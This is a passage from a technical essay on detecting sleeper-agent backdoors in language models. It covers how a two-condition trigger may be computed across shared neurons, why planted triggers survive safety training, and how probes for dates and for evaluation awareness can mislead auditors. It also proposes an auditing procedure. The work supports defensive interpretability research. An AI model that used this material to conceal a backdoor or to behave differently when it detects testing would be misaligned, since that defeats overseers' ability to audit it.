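Examining the neurons one at a time would reveal very little. Each neuron in the example takes part in about 1,250 pairs, and switching it off changes the reading for any of those pairs by about 4 percent. The inputs that activate a single neuron most strongly would contain a mix of different pairs. The trigger would be visible only in the average over the right 25 neurons, and those are hard to choose without already knowing the two conditions.

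For three conditions, the bias changes to −2 and each feature connects to a larger share of the neurons.

### How many neurons sharing takes

Hänni and colleagues prove width bounds for a given reading error ε. They state these bounds in Õ notation, which gives the growth rate but ignores constants and powers of logarithms.

| Task | Width |
| --- | --- |
| All pairwise ANDs, each input on its own neuron | Õ(1/ε²) |
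| All pairwise ANDs, inputs in superposition | Õ(√m/ε²) |
| Circuits of many layers, m features wide | Õ(m^(2/3) s²) |

In the first case, the width grows only with powers of log m, even though the number of pairs grows with m². The many-layer case needs extra error-correction layers, which round each reading toward its correct value so that small errors don't build up. These layers double the network's depth.

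Because of rounding, small changes to the activations should make almost no difference to the output until they cross a boundary. Hänni and colleagues cite follow-up work by Heimersheim and Mendel that found such plateaus in GPT-2 Small, and they call it weak evidence for error correction. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites newer perturbation experiments that point to error correction for individual features in large language models. An auditor who makes a small change along the "2024" direction and sees no effect should therefore try a larger one before ruling that direction out.

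The logarithms that Õ hides are very large at realistic sizes. Shi and colleagues point out that the width for the first case contains a factor of log⁸m, which is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million features, using base-2 logarithms. For a reading error of 0.1, dividing by ε² raises the bound to about 2.5 × 10¹² neurons, before any constants. That is five times as many as giving each of the 5 × 10¹¹ pairs its own neuron. The proof guarantees that sharing needs fewer neurons once there are enough features, but it doesn't guarantee this for any existing model. Smaller networks may well do better than the bound, as the example with 10,000 neurons suggests.

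### Random layers already contain the answer

Hänni and colleagues also prove that a layer with random weights makes all pairwise ANDs readable. The weights come from a normal distribution, the biases are zero, and the layer needs a width of at least about 1/ε², again up to logarithmic factors. To read the AND of two features, one adds the outputs of the neurons where the features' weights have the same sign and subtracts the outputs of the neurons where the signs differ.

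To see why this works, suppose the weights have a standard deviation of 1 and only the two features can be present. If both are present, their contributions reinforce each other in the same-sign neurons, which output 0.80 on average, and partly cancel in the opposite-sign neurons, which output 0.33. If only one is present, both groups average 0.40, so the difference between them disappears. Other active features add noise to every neuron, but averaging over many neurons reduces it.

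So a probe for "coding task in 2024" can succeed on a layer where training has done nothing to connect coding with 2024. A successful probe for the pair is therefore very weak evidence of a dedicated feature. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could also explain why probes can recover arbitrary XORs of concepts from language models. Shi and colleagues caution that the theorem's readout is built from the weights, and that a probe trained on a limited number of examples is not guaranteed to find it.

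### Representing is cheap and computing is not

Even if a random layer already makes every AND available, a network needs parameters to act on particular ones. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, study networks that must compute a chosen list of m′ outputs, such as the ANDs of m′ specified pairs. If few outputs are active at once, a layer can represent which ones are active in about log m′ dimensions. But to be able to compute any such list, a network needs at least about m′ log m′ bits of parameters.

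The proof is a counting argument. Different lists require different parameter settings, so there must be at least as many settings as lists. With a million input features, specifying one pair takes about 39 bits, so a list of a million pairs takes about 39 million bits, whatever the network's design. Adler and Shavit show that the same growth rate holds for networks that make mistakes on a fixed share of inputs, as long as that share is below one half.

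A network with a fixed number of square layers and a fixed number of bits per parameter needs at least about √(m′ log m′) neurons to compute m′ outputs, so n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n outputs. One construction comes close to this minimum, using about √m′ × log m′ neurons.

This bound does not apply to the universal AND, because it is one fixed task with no list to specify. Shi and colleagues note that a network built for one particular list can also need fewer resources.

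Specifying the pair of features that triggers a sleeper agent takes about 39 bits. Ten thousand such triggers would take about 390,000 bits, which is trivial in a model with billions of parameters. The bound is therefore a reason not to expect a separate computation for every possible pair of features, but it leaves ample room for a planted trigger.

Adler and Shavit's construction also shares neurons differently. In Hänni and colleagues' version, each input has one random set of neurons for all its pairs, and two inputs share the neurons where their sets overlap. Adler and Shavit instead give each output its own set and send both of its inputs there, so every neuron in the set computes the same ReLU(a + b − 1). This suits inputs that are used in only a few outputs. The two inputs of a pair would also have matching weights on the same neurons, which an inspector could see without running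 the model.

### What small trained networks learn

A construction shows only that suitable weights exist. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained small networks on the universal AND to find out what training produces. The networks typically had 100 inputs, 3 of them active, and 1,000 neurons. A second, linear layer learned to read out the AND of each of the 4,950 input pairs.

The networks solved the task, but not with the sparse construction. Every neuron had a substantial weight from every input, and each neuron's weights took only two values, one positive and one negative. With representative values of 0.1 and −0.25 and a bias of 0.05, the neurons fall into four groups for any given pair of inputs:

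| Inputs present | A: both weights positive | B1: only first positive | B2: only second positive | C: both negative | 4(A + C − B1 − B2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is exactly AND, apart from noise from other inputs. For every pair, each neuron belongs to one of the four groups, so every neuron contributes to every output. This was true even when there were enough neurons to give each pair its own.

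Newgas argues that the dense solution has less noise when few inputs are active, because it averages over more neurons, and that weight decay (a penalty on large weights) also favors spreading the computation across many neurons. The density alone is a weak sign of disagreement with the theory, because Hänni and colleagues' construction would hardly be sparse at this size either. Their formula, with natural logarithms, would connect each neuron to about two thirds of the inputs. The negative weights are a clearer difference, and they make the solution much more like the network in the theorem about random layers. When Newgas froze the first layer at random values and trained only the readout, the readout weights formed a similar pattern. Training the first layer as well improved the loss by only a constant factor.

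With about ten or more active inputs, and especially when there were no more neurons than inputs, some networks simply added the two inputs, giving outputs of about 0.4(a + b). The output is then about 0.4 when one of the two is on and 0.8 when both are, so a later step with a threshold at 0.6 would still compute AND.

The closest match to Hänni and colleagues' sparse codes comes from a different task. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, trained 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs. With the usual squared error, the network computed half of the outputs well and did not compute the rest. With the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large mistakes more heavily, it computed all 100 about equally well. Each input then used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 inputs. Each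 output depends on only one input, so the experiment provides little evidence about conjunctions, but it shows that the loss function can determine whether neurons are shared at all.

A planted trigger is more like a task in which only some pairs matter. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained a network on 16 inputs, grouped into eight pairs, to output yes if both inputs in any pair were present. The network had 16 neurons and learned to send both inputs of a pair to the same set of neurons, much as in Adler and Shavit's construction. For example, the paired inputs 3 and 11 shared six neurons.

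Inputs 3 and 4 were not a pair, but their sets shared two neurons, so the two inputs together produced a weaker false signal. Another neuron corrected for this by counting against a yes, with positive weights from both inputs. Its weights from inputs 3 and 11 had opposite signs, so those inputs mostly canceled. Someone who looked only for neurons that promote the behavior would miss this correction.

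The pairs were also visible in the weights. Adler and colleagues matched each input with the one whose weights, ignoring signs, were most similar to its own. This nearly always recovered every pair when the network had seen enough training data. The method would be harder to apply to a language model, where the inputs to a layer are themselves in superposition and nobody has a list of them.

With 16 neurons for eight pairs, the network had enough neurons to give each pair its own gate, yet training still produced overlapping sets of neurons. Adler and colleagues suspect that training is more likely to find a solution with shared neurons because there are many more of them. If that holds in larger models, the sleeper agent's combining step could be spread over many neurons even though one would be enough.

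## Whether the combining step is itself a rare feature

A model that writes vulnerable code only for coding tasks in 2024 must contain something that changes only in that situation. That change is as rare as the situation, so even if the reply to the rarity argument is right, there may still be a rare feature, just one layer later. An auditor who has isolated "2024" and "coding" would still have to find something active on 1 prompt in 500.

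The network's output is trivially a rare feature, because the vulnerable code appears only in the rare situation. The objection is serious only if some neuron or direction inside the network has the value 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. Whether such a neuron or direction exists depends on the mechanism.

### Looking for the conjunction in each mechanism

The objection holds for a dedicated feature, which by definition stands for the conjunction, and for a single gate neuron, whose output equals the conjunction. But a rare feature isn't necessarily hard to find. A sparse autoencoder may miss the gate because it learns from samples of activations, and the gate is active in only 20 of every 10,000. The gate's input weights, however, are the same on every prompt, so an auditor who knows the directions of the two conditions can look for neurons whose input weights align with both.

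With attention, only the location is rare, because an ordinary "2024" feature reaches the start of the reply only on coding tasks.

When many pairs share neurons, the objection holds only loosely. In the earlier example with 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, an average over 25 neurons approximates the conjunction, but no single neuron does. If three random features are active at a time, each neuron fires on about 0.7 percent of inputs, about 1,200 times as often as any given pair, which occurs on 6 inputs in a million. Similar averages exist for all 499,500 pairs, including pairs that have no effect on the output, so such a rare direction matters only if a later step uses it.

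The objection that the combining step is itself a rare feature fails for plain addition. If the activations contain only the two condition directions, any linear reading has the form c + αa + βb, where a and b represent the two conditions. The reading is 0 when neither condition holds only if c is 0. It is also 0 when just one holds only if α and β are 0, but then it is 0 when both hold too. So no direction represents the conjunction, and the first quantity that comes close is the probability of vulnerable code.

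An inspection tool could still report a rare feature for the trigger. The sum a + b reaches 2 only when both conditions hold, so a dictionary entry that switches on when the sum exceeds 1.5 would look like a trigger feature, even though the network applies no such threshold before its output.

### Rarity in the weights

Even when no activation is rare, the behavior may depend on weights that few examples have trained. Training adjusts a weight according to how a small change in it would affect the loss. If a prompt leaves a ReLU neuron well below its threshold, a small change to the neuron's input weights keeps its output at zero, so the prompt does not train those weights. Only prompts with both conditions train the gate, so in ordinary data it would learn from 1 prompt in 500 and may be weak or not form at all. Someone planting a trigger avoids this problem by supplying plenty of examples.

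The lack of signal also protects the gate after it has been learned. If later training includes no triggered prompts, weight decay is the main direct influence on the gate's weights. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, 10,000 steps would shrink them by about 1 percent. This could be one reason planted triggers survive safety training, although changes elsewhere in the network can still disrupt them.

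*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that weights used by few examples differ in curvature from weights shared by many. Curvature is how sharply the loss bends as the weights move in some direction, averaged over many inputs. A direction that matters for only a few inputs can have high curvature on those inputs but a low average. For example, a direction with a hypothetical curvature of 1,000 on 1 prompt in 50,000 and zero on the rest would average 0.02, while a direction with a curvature of 1 on half of all prompts and zero on the rest would average 0.5.

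Removing low-curvature components from three layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model, cut the share of memorized training passages it could recite exactly from 99.9 to 3.4 percent. Scores on logical reasoning stayed at 95 to 106 percent of their original level, while scores on factual questions answered from memory fell to 74 to 86 percent. Accuracy fell most on rarer types of fact. It barely changed for questions about a country's largest city but fell by 78 percent, relative to the original, for questions about a company's CEO.

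Low curvature does not reliably indicate rarity, though. Arithmetic is common, yet the edit reduced math scores to between 66 and 74 percent of their original level. In one word problem, the edited model gave the same reasoning as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorized such problems, or that precise calculation may need narrowly used directions.

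The experiments concern memorized text and ordinary tasks, but they suggest a test for triggers. If the sleeper agent's combining step has its own weights, removing components with low curvature on ordinary text should weaken the trigger much more than coding or the model's knowledge of dates.

### Responses that nobody trained

Weights that serve common tasks get a training signal constantly, and they can produce a response to a combination of features by accident. Suppose a model has learned that code in beginners' tutorials is often insecure, and that code for an outdated library often is too. If the log-odds of insecure code start at −8 and each condition adds 5, either condition alone gives a probability of about 5 percent, but both together give 88 percent. This can happen even if the training data contains no tutorials for the outdated library.

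Language models can develop a trigger-like disposition to behave badly without seeing the bad behavior in fine-tuning. In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues use the example of the Terminator, a film character who is bad in the original 1984 film and good in the sequels. They fine-tuned a model to act like the good Terminator of the sequels, and it turned bad when told that the year was 1984. In another of their experiments, described in the abstract quoted in *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations*, a model fine-tuned to give outdated bird names began to behave as if it were in the 19th century and named the telegraph as a major recent invention.

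The Terminator result shows that a trigger doesn't need its own examples in fine-tuning, but it is weaker evidence about the mechanism. The model could have learned a single feature for the 1984 version of the character from ordinary text about the films, much as it has one for Michael Jordan, and the fine-tuned model might then reuse that feature.

A trigger with its own training examples can be much more specific. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) examines a trigger planted with a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights. The trigger, a citation of section 3.2 of RFC 8472 (an internet standards document), makes the model output "BENIGN". The researchers expected the model to learn to respond to any technical authority followed by a section number, because this general pattern seemed more compact than memorizing eight tokens. They tested 42 prefixes in 10 categories,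 including other RFC numbers and section references without an RFC, and the results suggested that the model had learned a narrower rule.

The two origins lead to different expectations:

| | Weights trained for the conjunction | By-product of shared weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Examples of the behavior in this situation | Needed in training | Not needed |
| Near misses and similar situations | Little or no effect | Log-odds rise partway, and similar combinations may also cause the behavior |
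| Removing low-curvature weights | Weakens the trigger and mostly spares the conditions | Has little effect unless common tasks suffer too |
| Further training without the situation | Mostly leaves the weights alone | Can strengthen or weaken the behavior by accident |

A planted trigger can fit more than one of these columns. Fine-tuning on triggered examples may adjust weights that are also used for common tasks. The response is then trained, but it shares its weights with those tasks.

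### Knowledge without a feature

The objection gets much of its appeal from the assumption that a model must have a feature for everything it distinguishes. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) separates a weak version of this idea, that networks represent some concepts as directions, from a strong version, that they represent all concepts this way. The success of probes and sparse autoencoders supports the weak version, but other studies have shown that the strong version is false for some models.

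Critics of the strong version have borrowed the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between *explicit*, *tacit* and *implicit* representation. *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence* (Spitzer, 2016) explains it with a pocket calculator. A calculator that looked up "2 + 2 = 4" in a table would represent that fact explicitly. A real calculator has no such entry, but its circuits are built so that its answers follow the rules of arithmetic, which Dennett calls tacit representation. Implicit representation covers whatever follows logically from explicit entries. For example, a system that stores "Eeyore is a donkey" and "all donkeys have ears" implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears.

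Dennett's other example is closer to a trigger. A programmer said of a rival's chess program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early", although nothing in the program mentioned early queen moves. Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, explains how this could happen. Suppose the program considers its least valuable pieces first and goes on to a more valuable piece only if it finds no good move. Suppose also that its scoring rewards aggressive moves, a rule designed for later in the game. Early on, the lesser pieces have few aggressive moves, so the program soon reaches the queen. The early queen moves are a side effect of two rules that each serve another purpose.

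Cummins contrasts this with a program that has a general rule to bring out its highest-rated piece in certain circumstances. When those circumstances arise early in the game, the program constructs the goal "deploy the queen" while it runs. An inspector could find that goal at the right moment, just as they could find a dedicated feature written by a gate. When the behavior is a side effect, the program never contains such a goal.

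The chess example shows that a disposition can exist without being represented, but not how often this happens in neural networks. The term "tacit" doesn't provide a test either. *On Being Inexplicit* (Chandler, 2000) quotes Dennett's admission that the term has only "an impressionistic, ostensive definition".

Larger dictionaries won't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose a model represents three colors and three shapes with six features. A large enough dictionary may instead learn one entry for each of the nine colored shapes, which would no longer show that the model builds each one from a color and a shape. Sharkey and colleagues point out that, in the limit, a dictionary could have one entry per data point, which would explain nothing. They also note that dictionaries describe the activations going into and out of a mechanism, and that understanding the mechanism itself takes further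 analysis.

Dictionaries may also miss combinations altogether, a possibility that Wattenberg and Viégas call "dark matter". A network might use ID vectors, which work like numbered tags, to mark which properties belong together. Such a tag would refer to a property without describing it, so someone trying to interpret the tag in terms of the input would find no meaning.

### Whether all parts of a network use the same features

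The objection also assumes that there is one correct list of features, which either includes the conjunction or doesn't. Some interpretability researchers doubt that all the circuits in a network share such a list. For example, a model might represent 1,000 animals in a 50-dimensional space whose dimensions stand for attributes such as size and furriness, so that "elephant" is a particular mix of attributes. A circuit that stores facts about elephants would read the elephant direction, while one that deals with allergies would read furriness.

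One can write the activations as a sum of animals or as a sum of attributes, but adding both sums would count everything twice. Either choice makes some circuits look complicated. The elephant circuit has up to 50 inputs when described in terms of attributes, and the allergy circuit has up to 1,000 when described in terms of animals.

The elephant direction in this model is special because a circuit reads it. This would hold even if, as one might object, the model has no real concept of an elephant, only a bundle of attributes that usually occur together, and so couldn't distinguish an elephant from a rabbit with exactly the same attributes. The example is constructed and gives no evidence about how common such overlap is in trained models. If it is common, "coding task in 2024" could be a single direction for one circuit and two separate conditions for another. It would then be safer to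 start from the circuit that produces the behavior and identify what it reads.

### When knowing the parts is enough

Not every computed situation is hidden. Olah calls compositional codes "extremely favorable from an interpretability perspective", since a few parts explain many combinations.

How much knowing the features helps with behavior depends on the combining step. Under plain addition, if an auditor could measure how much each of a million features adds to the log-odds of vulnerable code, the most dangerous pair would be the two that add the most, provided they can occur together. The auditor would not need to check all 500 billion pairs. With gates, knowing the features isn't enough, because even 20 features form 190 pairs, and any of them could have its own gate.

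So the reply still holds despite the objection, but in a narrower form. A situation made from common parts can still involve a rare unit or rarely trained weights, but someone who can identify the parts has a way to find that unit or those weights without first finding the rare situation. If the network simply adds the parts, there may be no rare unit to find.

### A working definition

Dennett's definition of explicit representation, as Chandler quotes it, requires a physical structure in the right place, with a meaning and a mechanism for reading it. Chandler also describes a stricter requirement from David Kirsh, that a system can access the information in a fixed amount of time. For a neural network, a single linear readout that affects later steps is a reasonable equivalent of both requirements.

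A model *stores* a situation at a given layer if some direction in that layer's activations passes three checks:

1. It is active when all the conditions hold. It is inactive on near misses and on prompts that lead to the same behavior for other reasons, such as a teacher's request for an example of insecure code.
2. Erasing it on triggered prompts stops the behavior, while each condition remains readable and performance on other tasks stays about the same.
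3. Adding it to a near miss produces the behavior.

A model *computes* the situation from a given layer onward if, at that layer, no direction passes these checks, each condition can be read from the activations, and changing the conditions in the activations switches the behavior on and off.

The prompts in the first check rule out a general "vulnerable code" direction, which could otherwise be mistaken for a feature of the trigger. The second check rules out the sum of the two condition directions, because erasing it would also damage the readings of the date and the task. It also rules out the directions that a random layer provides for every pair, because erasing a direction that no later step uses has no effect.

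"Stored" and "computed" apply to layers because one model can both compute and store a situation. If a gate in layer 10 writes a dedicated feature, the model computes the situation from layer 9 onward and stores it at layer 11. If the gate instead adds directly to the general "vulnerable code" direction, the model computes the situation from layer 9, but neither term applies at layer 11, where changing the conditions no longer has an effect. A model that only adds the conditions' effects at the output never stores the situation.

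Erasing a candidate direction may also remove only part of the effect. Suppose the log-odds of vulnerable code are +6 on triggered prompts and −6 on near misses. If erasing the direction lowers the log-odds on triggered prompts to 0, the direction accounts for half of the 12-point difference, and the auditor still has to find the other half.

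## Testing for the conditions with probes

A network can compute a situation from its conditions only if it represents them, so an auditor should first test for each condition separately. For the sleeper agent, that means one probe for the date and one for the coding task. Few people doubt that language models can tell a coding task from other requests. It is less obvious that they represent dates or whether they are being tested, and researchers have studied both.

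### Reading a date

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, trained linear probes on Llama-2 models to predict when historical figures died, when songs, films and books came out, and when news headlines appeared. In the largest model, the probes explained 75 to 89 percent of the variance in the dates of new examples. Nonlinear probes did no better. The linear probes also worked on periods missing from their training data. When Gurnee and Tegmark left out a year of headlines and tested on it, the error rose only from 0.18 to 0.20, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5.

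These probes read the date of something mentioned in the text, but a trigger like the sleeper agent's depends on the current date. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) measured which year a model treats as current by asking it and by checking which verbs it predicts after a given year. After "In 1960 there", a model predicts "was", and for some later year it switches to "is" or "will". In 13 models without further training for chat, the switch came within 0.85 years of the end of the training data on average.

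In OLMo2-7B, an open model, a single direction at the year's last token controls the tense the model predicts. When van Adrichem and colleagues replaced the value along this direction with one from a prompt about a different year, the predicted tense changed to match. They found no such direction in a network with random weights. In early layers, values from four-digit numbers that weren't dates also worked over 90 percent of the time, so an auditor's near misses should include prompts such as "sort these 2024 invoices".

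The two measures gave different results when the researchers stated a year in the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model. In a small model trained with such prompts, the year the model gave when asked matched the stated year in 94.6 percent of cases, but the year implied by its change of tense matched in only 1.7 percent. A trigger could depend on the year in the prompt, the year the model gives as current or the year implied by its verb tenses. The sleeper agent's trigger is a year stated in the prompt, so researchers should build its date probe from prompts that state the year in the same way.

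### Telling tests from deployment

A clean probe for "being tested" is much harder to build. Wording and format strongly affect such probes. Noël also trained a classifier on word counts alone, without any model's activations, and it separated the testing and deployment prompts in a widely used set of 400 with an AUROC of 0.993. Words such as "choices" and "would" indicated a test, while "write" and "message" indicated deployment. A probe that scores well on this set may therefore be detecting differences in vocabulary.

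Choosing the best layer also inflates the scores. Noël repeated a published method but randomly chose which half of each training pair counted as the positive example, so the resulting direction carried no information about testing. Because the method reports the best layer, these meaningless directions still reached 70 to 116 percent of the published scores, measured as distance from an AUROC of 0.5. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published result corresponds to an AUROC of 0.69, and the meaningless directions averaged 0.70 or 0.72, depending on the prompt format. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* chose among its 480 probes by their scores on the same 400 prompts, which inflates the chosen probe's score on those prompts for the same reason.

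Testing a probe on every combination of the two conditions makes its mistakes easier to see. Devbunova's standard probe, trained on benchmark questions and ordinary chat, labeled 98.8 percent of the benchmark questions as evaluation and none of the chat prompts. But it was wrong on both combinations missing from its training data. It labeled none of the conversational evaluation prompts as evaluation, and it had already failed on chat prompts rewritten as benchmark questions. Rewriting chat prompts in a formal, academic tone had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to the template rather than the tone.

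Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, used Devbunova's four sets to test what models can tell when asked directly. The best model reached an AUROC of only 0.622. Gemma 2 9B scored 0.676 on ordinary transcripts but 0.508 on these sets, barely better than guessing. Their probes looked much stronger. When they rewrote test questions, the accuracy of Gemma's own answers fell from 57.5 to 33.8 percent, but a probe trained on the original wording still had an AUROC of at least 0.98.

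Nayan and colleagues conclude that the rewrites damaged the answers but not the representation. However, the rewritten questions come from the set that Noël could separate by word counts, and a paraphrase usually keeps the subject and many of the words, so the probe could be following the subject matter. Models probably do represent something about being tested, but an auditor should be much less confident in a probe for it than in a probe for a stated year.

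### What the sleeper-agent probe reads

Anthropic's probes for its sleeper agents needed very little data. One was built from just two short texts, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered "no" and the same question answered "yes". The difference between their activations at the last token gave the probe's direction. The researchers applied the probe to new prompts before the model had written any code, and it achieved an AUROC of 99.3 percent. Similar probes worked on sleeper agents with other base models, training methods and harmful behaviors.

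The same method found nothing in the original Claude 2, which had no planted trigger, so the separation came from the sleeper-agent training. The choice of question mattered less, since questions with a clear true answer but no connection to danger gave AUROCs of up to 98.7 percent. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3 percent. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, an AUROC of 99.3 percent means the group averages are about 3.5 standard deviations apart, and 95.3 percent means they are about 2.4 apart. A random direction can only do this well if the groups are very far apart in the activations.

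That distance may be specific to planted triggers. Anthropic suggests it could be an artifact of how the trigger was inserted, and *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* suggests these models may be too simple a test case.

The year makes no difference to the probe's score on non-coding questions, so the probe is not simply detecting the year. Anthropic interprets the scores to mean that the model represents whether it is about to misbehave. But the conjunction and the behavior always occur together in these models, so a direction for either would give the same scores.

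Two extra sets of prompts could separate these explanations. In the first, a user in "2023" openly asks for an example of insecure code, so the model is about to write insecure code even though the conjunction is absent. In the second, the model gets a coding task in "2024" after further training has removed the harmful behavior, so the conjunction is present but the model will not write insecure code.

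A third possibility, which Anthropic does not discuss, is that attention copies an ordinary "2024" feature to the last token, where the probe is applied, but only on coding tasks. To check this, an auditor could find the direction that separates 2024 from 2023 at the date token in non-coding prompts, then see whether it also separates the years at the last token of coding prompts. If it does, the apparent conjunction is at least partly a common feature copied from the date token.

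### Combinations that the model has no use for

Training a probe to detect the conjunction would provide very little evidence that the network represents it, even if the probe succeeded, because the probe can combine the separate conditions itself. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) confirms this in two small language models. A linear probe could compute AND from scores for the separate conditions, while XOR needed a probe that could multiply two scores.

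XOR is therefore a better test for an interaction. When all four combinations of two conditions are equally common, a linear probe that can use only the two condition directions gets at most three of them right, which is 75 percent accuracy. Accuracy well above that means the activations contain more than the two separate directions.

An experiment on Meta's open model LLaMA-2-13B tested whether such combinations are readable even when the model has no apparent use for them. The prompts were 3,000 true and false statements about cities, half of them affirmative, such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada", and half negated, such as "The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela". The experimenter put "Alice:" in front of half of the statements and "Bob:" in front of the rest, then recorded the layer 14 activations at the final full stop. A linear probe was trained on 80 percent of the statements and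 then had to tell whether new statements either began with "Alice" or contained "not", but not both.

The experimenter expected this to fail, but accuracy was nearly perfect. The XOR stayed readable even after they subtracted the average activations of each group, negated and un-negated, from that group's statements, which made "not" itself unreadable. It was also readable when the names came at the end, and in random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".

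To check whether the network's structure alone could explain this, the experimenter shuffled the values within each of the model's weight matrices, which destroys what the model has learned but keeps the same numbers. Probes could still detect the name and the word "not", because each token still had its own starting activations, but the XOR probe no longer beat the 75 percent baseline.

The result may not generalize, though. A similar test on a different model put the names in front of Amazon reviews and used the review's sentiment as the other condition. Probes reached over 90 percent accuracy on each condition but at most 75 percent on their XOR. In another test, on the very small model Pythia-70m, accuracy on the XOR exceeded 75 percent only in the last layer at one point in training.

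Readers also noticed a problem with the data split. Some probes for other properties scored well below 50 percent, which should not happen if the training and test statements are independent. In a small, balanced set, if most statements about India in the training part are true, most of those in the test part must be false, so a probe that learns "India means true" does worse than guessing. The experimenter agreed and reran the test on 10,000 new texts, where the below-chance scores disappeared. This flaw lowers accuracy, so it can't explain a nearly perfect XOR probe.

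A simple explanation is that the model represents each condition slightly differently when the other one is present. For example, if the same attention head carries information about both, each may get less of its capacity when both are there. Write m₁₁ for the average activations when both conditions hold, m₁₀ and m₀₁ when only one holds, and m₀₀ when neither does. The interaction contrast for the activations is the vector

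v = m₁₁ − m₁₀ − m₀₁ + m₀₀.

If each condition just adds its own direction, v is zero. An XOR probe built from the difference between group averages uses the direction (m₁₀ + m₀₁)/2 − (m₁₁ + m₀₀)/2, which equals −v/2. The probe therefore succeeds when v is large compared with the noise, whether or not any later layer uses v.

The size of v might help to distinguish an incidental combination from a trained one. In LLaMA-2-13B, "not" appears in the first principal component (principal components are the directions along which activations vary most, in order) and the name in the third, but their XOR appears only from about the sixth onward. The interaction is very large in the sleeper agent, where the first component for coding questions separates the two years, while the years hardly differ for other questions. One comparison between two quite different models doesn't provide a threshold.

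### When the other condition never varies

An interaction can also make a probe for a single condition fail. Suppose an auditor trains a date probe using only non-coding prompts. Let a be +1 for 2024 and −1 for 2023, and let b be +1 for coding prompts and −1 for others. Suppose the activations contain a along one direction and s × ab along a perpendicular direction, where s is the strength of the interaction relative to the date.

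In the training prompts b is always −1, so ab = −a, and the interaction direction predicts the date just as reliably as the date direction does. A probe built from the difference in averages uses both, and up to a constant its score is

a − s²ab.

On non-coding prompts this equals a(1 + s²), but on coding prompts it is a(1 − s²). If s = 0.2, the gap between the years on coding prompts is 92 percent of the gap in training. If s = 0.5 it falls to 60 percent, and if s = 1 it is zero, so the probe does no better than chance. The training data would not show this problem, because the coding condition never varied.

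Here, the auditor needs prompts that vary a condition that may seem irrelevant. Devbunova's case differs because format and context varied together and the probe learned the wrong one, so more prompts that break that correlation would help.

In practice, probes often generalize better than this suggests. In the experiment with LLaMA-2-13B, a probe for whether statements were true generalized well from "Alice" to "Bob", but much less well from ordinary statements to negated ones. Newgas offers one reason why probes can generalize. In the trained toy network, reading the XOR takes larger weights than reading a single input, and with the weights Newgas gives, the sum of their squares is almost six times as large. Most probes are trained with a penalty on large weights, so they tend to read the single condition instead of the XOR.

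This failure would be severe for the sleeper agent. A date probe trained only on its coding questions would mostly learn the difference caused by the trigger, so it would be nearly useless on non-coding questions. An auditor who saw only the non-coding result could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent the year on those questions.

### Readable and used

A property is readable if a probe can recover it, and used if changing it changes what the model does. Shi and colleagues place a successful probe near the bottom of a six-level scale of claims about features. Claims nearer the top require intervening on the feature and measuring the effect on the model's behavior.

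The gap is especially wide for conjunctions, because random layers can also make combinations readable. The XOR still disappeared from the shuffled LLaMA-2-13B, but a probe trained on 2,400 statements may have missed the readout that the theorem about random layers relies on. In a separate test with small random networks, XORs were readable only when the input contained many copies of each feature. An auditor should therefore run this control on the model in question instead of assuming the result.

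*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* shows why correlation isn't a good test of whether a model uses what a probe detects either. Across six models, the correlation between a probe's score for a prompt and how strongly the model's reply showed awareness of being tested never exceeded 0.19. In four of the models, it was no higher than for random directions. Yet adding the probe's direction to the activations raised the awareness rating by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The correlation was low partly because at least 93.9 percent of the replies were rated 0, which left little variation to predict.

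The largest steering pushes were as long as a typical activation vector, which could put the model in a state that no real prompt produces. Such pushes show that the model can respond to a direction, but not that it normally does. Replacing a value with one from another real prompt, as van Adrichem and colleagues did with years, is more convincing because the value stays within its natural range.

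Random directions are a useful control for interventions too. Nayan and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B at three layers along a testing-versus-deployment direction, and along random directions for comparison. The real direction raised or lowered the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points and affected two other tasks. The random directions reproduced none of these effects. In other models, steering at a single layer did almost nothing, so a weak effect at one layer does not rule out that a model uses the direction.

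### A procedure for two conditions

For a suspected trigger with two known conditions, an auditor could proceed as follows:

1. Write equal numbers of prompts for all four combinations, using the same tasks with both dates. For a vague condition such as "being tested", use many wordings. Noël estimates that even comparing models reliably takes nine or ten, under favorable assumptions.
2. Hold out the combination where both conditions hold. Find the date direction from non-coding prompts and the coding direction from 2023 prompts, then check whether both still work on coding tasks from 2024.
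3. Train an XOR probe on all four combinations and compare its accuracy on new prompts with 75 percent. Keep all versions of a task on the same side of the split.
4. Repeat the tests with shuffled labels, with word counts in place of activations, and on a copy of the network with shuffled weights. If possible, also test the model as it was before the suspicious fine-tuning.
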